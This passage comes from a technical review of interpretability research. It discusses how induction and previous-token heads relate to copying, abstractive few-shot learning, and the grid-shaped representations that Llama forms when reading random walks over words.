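Part of the matching may come from the random starting weights. Şahin and colleagues took the output of an early layer in a partly trained ordinary model, where that layer had a strong previous-token head, and inserted it into an untrained model. This raised the highest prefix-matching score in later layers from 0.076 to 0.122. Some of the heads that responded went on to become strong prefix-matching heads. Previous-token heads are useful for other purposes, such as joining the pieces of a word, so Hapax does little to discourage them. Once they exist, some later heads may match prefixes slightly even when training doesn't reward copying.

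The two kinds of learning may also share this first step. Removing the two strongest previous-token heads reduced the ordinary model's few-shot accuracy almost to zero, but hurt the Hapax model less. The ordinary model may therefore use part of the induction circuit for abstractive tasks, even though other models can learn those tasks while relying on it less.

### What repetition contributes

The two experiments removed different things, which may explain why they seem to disagree about repetition. Chen and colleagues corrupted similar phrases as well as exact repeats, while Hapax keeps most phrases that are only similar. In the passage about newborns, it still rewards the model for predicting "2013" after "Infant mortality in", as long as "in 2013" hasn't occurred before. Hapax can therefore remove much of the reward for copying while keeping many of the patterns that resemble worked examples.

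The two methods also test different stages of a model's development. Adding noise to an existing model's training text can make it lose an ability, whereas Hapax tests whether the ability forms in the first place. Both methods do more than remove repetition, since they make copying a worse guess at the positions they target. But Hapax provides better evidence that abstractive learning can develop with little copying, because it leaves the input intact and its random-masking control isolates the effect on copying.

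The result also limits what one can conclude when induction heads and the fall in loss along a text change together, as they did in Chen, Luo and Pan's retraining experiments. In the Hapax model, the token-loss difference got worse during training, even as few-shot accuracy on abstractive tasks improved. When Şahin and colleagues counted only tokens that copying couldn't predict, the ordinary and Hapax models showed no significant difference, and the ordinary model's sudden jump disappeared. Repetition in the training text therefore explains much of the sudden fall in loss, but not the ability to do abstractive tasks such as answering "Egypt" with "Cairo".

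## Random walks over a grid of words

The capitals prompt draws on an association that the model learned in training. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025, *ICLR*) designed a task where such associations are useless, because the prompt alone determines which words go together. They argue that language models solve it by rearranging their internal representations into a map of these relations. A 2026 reply attributes both the correct predictions and the map to induction circuits, which combine previous-token heads and induction heads.

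### The task and the map

The experimenters randomly place 16 common words, such as "apple", "bird" and "milk", on a four-by-four grid. They start at one word, repeatedly step to a random horizontal or vertical neighbour, and write down each word they reach. The model reads this list without seeing the grid and has to predict the next word. Its accuracy is the total probability it gives to the current word's neighbours. Guessing among the 16 words would score about 19%.

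Park and colleagues mainly tested Llama 3.1 8B. They got similar results with four other Llama and Gemma models, which had 1 to 9 billion parameters. Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, repeated the experiment with walks of 1,400 words. Llama's accuracy rose to about 90% after roughly 1,000 words.

As with invented pairings, counts from the training text can't explain this rise, because they might favour "pie" after "apple" however the grid is arranged. Estimating transitions from the context explains it much better, since the walk is a Markov chain. After 1,000 words, the add-one rule would give valid neighbours about 84% of the probability, and adding a half instead of one would raise this to 91%. A predictor can therefore match Llama's accuracy without using the fact that the words form a grid.

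Park and colleagues focused on what happened inside the model. For each word, they averaged the residual-stream vectors after layer 26 of 32 across the word's occurrences in the latest 50 tokens. They then used principal component analysis to plot these averages along the two directions of greatest variation. With enough context, the 16 points formed a slightly distorted grid. When they arranged words in a ring instead, "apple" and "orange" were close together in an early layer but almost opposite each other by layer 26, as on the ring.

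The words' usual meanings sometimes still dominate the model's representations. When the experimenters put the days of the week on a ring in a scrambled order, the two main directions still showed the normal order of the week, and the new ring appeared only in the third and fourth. The model nevertheless learned to predict neighbours on the new ring.

To measure how well the representations fit the grid, Park and colleagues used the Dirichlet energy:

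$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2$$

Here $h_i$ is the average vector for word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbours have similar vectors. It reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly, so Park and colleagues concluded that the model first learns the structure and then uses it to predict. They suggested that the network in effect searches for a low-energy arrangement.

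They also considered copying and rejected it. They assumed that a copying model would predict perfectly after the current word had appeared in the context once or, in a second version, twice. For a grid of 25 words, these assumptions give accuracies of 87% and 60% after 50 words. Llama's accuracy rose slowly at first and then steeply, which matches neither version. This rules out flawless copying after one or two sightings, but not a copying circuit that gains influence gradually as transitions recur.

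### How copying could produce both results

Consecutive words in a walk are always neighbours, so an induction circuit that recalls an earlier transition always predicts a valid neighbour. Arditi argues that this is enough for the task.

The grid shape could come from the first half of the same circuit. Previous-token heads mix each word's vector with information about the word before it, which here is always a neighbour. Over a long walk, each neighbour comes before a given word about equally often. A word's average vector should therefore contain the word itself plus an average of its neighbours:

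$$\tilde e_i = e_i + \frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{j \text{ next to } i} e_j$$

Here $e_i$ is the word's original vector and $n_i$ is its number of neighbours. Consider a grid of six words:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| moth | lamp | fern |
| cup | oak | pin |

Suppose the original vectors have length 1 and are all at right angles, which is nearly true of random vectors with thousands of entries. Every pair of words then starts out 1.41 apart. After mixing, "moth" becomes moth + ½(lamp + cup), and its distances to the other words depend on the grid:

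| Word | Steps from "moth" | Vector after mixing | Distance before | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 1 | cup + ½(moth + oak) | 1.41 | 1.00 |
| lamp | 1 | lamp + ⅓(moth + fern + oak) | 1.41 | 1.08 |
| oak | 2 | oak + ⅓(lamp + cup + pin) | 1.41 | 1.47 |
| fern | 2 | fern + ½(lamp + pin) | 1.41 | 1.58 |
| pin | 3 | pin + ½(fern + oak) | 1.41 | 1.73 |

"Moth" and "cup" move closer together because each now contains part of the other. "Moth" and "fern" both contain half of "lamp", while "moth" and "pin" have nothing in common. Mixing also lowers the energy, which is the sum of the squared distances between the seven neighbouring pairs, from 14 to 8, although it involves no search for a low-energy arrangement and no prediction of the next word.

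Arditi applied the same step once to 16 random vectors with 4,096 entries each. Principal component analysis showed no pattern beforehand and a clear four-by-four grid afterwards. Llama's individual vectors also showed signs of mixing. For example, when "math" followed "plane", its vectors tended to lie between the average vectors for the two words.

Unlike this simple model, a real network transforms vectors in its heads before adding them and mixes information over many layers. Arditi also points out that previous-token heads work from the start of a sequence, whereas the grid becomes clear only after many words. Averaging over more tokens can't fully explain the delay, because Park and colleagues used a window of 50 tokens even in much longer contexts.

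Yang, Tanaka and Hu (2025) had already proposed a fuller explanation in *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations*. Yang and Tanaka also co-wrote the original study. The paper shows that when many layers average words with their neighbours, differences between adjacent words fade faster than differences between opposite sides of the grid, so the overall layout comes to dominate. Each word's vector also settles only as the context grows, which could explain the delay. The proof takes the attention patterns as given, but four simple patterns, including attention to neighbours, account for over 70% of the attention connections in real models.

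In Yang and colleagues' theory, the averaging makes the energy fall, and they say the falling energy is "not the fundamental cause" of the shape. So two of the original authors had already moved towards a mixing explanation before Arditi's reply. The theory explains how the shape forms, but it doesn't show whether the model needs the shape to predict the next word.

### Removing the heads

To test the copying explanation, Arditi ranked Llama's 1,024 heads by how strongly they showed each attention pattern on repeated random tokens. Setting the outputs of the top heads to zero gave these approximate results, averaged over 16 walks:

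| Heads removed | Final accuracy | Effect of more context | Grid shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | Accuracy rises | Clear |
| Top 4 induction heads | 60% | Accuracy still rises | – |
| Top 32 induction heads | 40% | Accuracy still rises | Remains |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | Below 60% | Accuracy levels off | – |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | 30% | Accuracy levels off | Disrupted |
| 32 random heads | 85% | Accuracy rises | – |

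The random heads came from outside the top 32 of either list, and Arditi averaged over four such sets. Removing these heads had little effect, which is good evidence that the task relies heavily on induction circuits.

The grid shape remained when 32 induction heads were removed, but accuracy fell by more than half, so the shape alone isn't enough for good predictions. Removing the previous-token heads disrupts both the shape and the input that induction heads need, so that result can't show whether the shape itself helps prediction.

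Arditi writes in the conference abstract that induction circuits can "fully" explain performance on the task. This is true in the sense that copying would be enough to solve it. The removal experiments alone support a weaker claim, because accuracy without the top 32 induction heads was still twice chance and kept rising with context. The remaining accuracy might come from weaker induction heads or from another mechanism.

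### Does the model use the shape?

Park and colleagues had run a preliminary test of this. They changed the current word's vector only along the main two or three directions, to match another word's position. The model's top prediction was then a neighbour of the other word 57% of the time with two directions and 68% with three, compared with 17% without the change.

In *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, Ransome (2026) removed three directions that captured most of the grid shape. Accuracy fell from 89.4% to 69.5%, while removing three random directions left it at 89.7%. Accuracy was 28% with 32 copying heads removed (apparently Arditi's previous-token heads), and 20% with the grid directions removed as well. Ransome concludes that the shape is part of how these heads help the model predict.

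These experiments show that information in the grid directions affects the model's predictions, but they don't show that the model uses the grid as a map. The same directions help to distinguish one word from another, and an induction head relies on those distinctions to look up the right word. Moving the vector for "apple" towards the average for "sand" could simply make the head retrieve what followed "sand".

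Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, gave Llama 3.1 8B a mixture of walks from a grid and a ring. When the grid and ring used the same 16 words in equal proportions, both shapes appeared in the model's representations, in directions at right angles. The researchers argue that copying would blend the shapes. But they don't report running the neighbour-mixing model on the same walks, so it is unclear whether mixing could also produce two separate shapes.

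They then copied the residual stream at the last position of a grid prompt into a ring prompt that ended in the same word. Copying it after layer 16 moved the model's preference 60% of the way from ring neighbours to grid neighbours, and copying it after layer 30 moved it 99% of the way. The layer 30 result is unsurprising because the model has almost finished computing its prediction by then.

After the late transplants, the model also favoured grid neighbours that had never appeared next to the current word in the ring prompt. Kowalyshyn and colleagues treat this as evidence against simple recall, but an induction circuit could have retrieved those neighbours during the grid walk, before the transplant. The transplanted vector came from a walk of 1,400 tokens, in which the model would normally have seen each of those transitions many times.

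Adding the average difference between grid and ring vectors, multiplied by five, moved the preference 45% of the way, while control vectors had almost no effect. Neighbours absent from the ring prompt were still much harder to promote. Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that copying and a representation of the overall structure work together. Their results are consistent with this, but recalled transitions alone may be enough to explain each of their tests.

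### Telling a map from recalled transitions

Next-word prediction can't easily distinguish the two explanations, because both lead to the same answers. A better test requires an answer that the walk never shows directly. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) followed each walk with examples of a rule, such as mapping each word to the one two places below it. A map of the grid makes the rule easy to apply, but no transition in the walk contains the answer.

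They tested four open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, whose representations took the grid's shape. On the four-by-four grid, the models got about 40% right with the two-step rule. Even this may overstate what they learned, because the six examples use up 12 of the 16 words, and guessing among the three left besides the query would be right a third of the time. Some models scored above 75% when the prompt listed each word's coordinates, so difficulty with the rule itself doesn't explain all the errors. The grid shape was also weaker in the vectors for words in the examples than for the same words in the walk.

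The models struggled even to name a word's neighbour when the walk was in the user's message and they had to answer in the reply. Lepori and colleagues conclude that the representations are largely inert outside the walk. Four reasoning models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did better when the words formed a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids.

Models may need examples of how to use the map. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) gives them several complete demonstrations, each with its own walk and example pairs. It tests two-step relations and excludes questions whose answer appeared exactly two positions from the queried word in the walk. This prevents direct copying, but a model could still combine two recalled transitions from different parts of the walk.

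Another approach is to make individual transitions less informative. In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026), each place on the grid has several words, and the walk shows one of them at random. With four words per place, a link between two places corresponds to 16 word pairs in each direction. A model that learned which words share a place could predict pairs it had never seen, whereas a model relying on literal recall could predict only pairs that had already appeared.

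A more direct test would use a link that the walk hasn't crossed yet. Suppose a walk over the six words above goes "moth lamp fern pin oak cup". Recall can't predict the next word, because nothing has followed "cup" yet. Reversing an earlier transition would suggest "oak", but only a model that had inferred the rectangular layout would also favour "moth". The walks would have to be short, because the longer a link goes unused, the more likely it is that the link doesn't exist. If "cup" had two neighbours, five visits in a row would all lead to "oak" only 3% of the time. It would be strong evidence that a model uses a map if it gave "moth" extra probability early in such walks, and lost this preference when researchers removed the grid directions but kept its ability to recall seen transitions.
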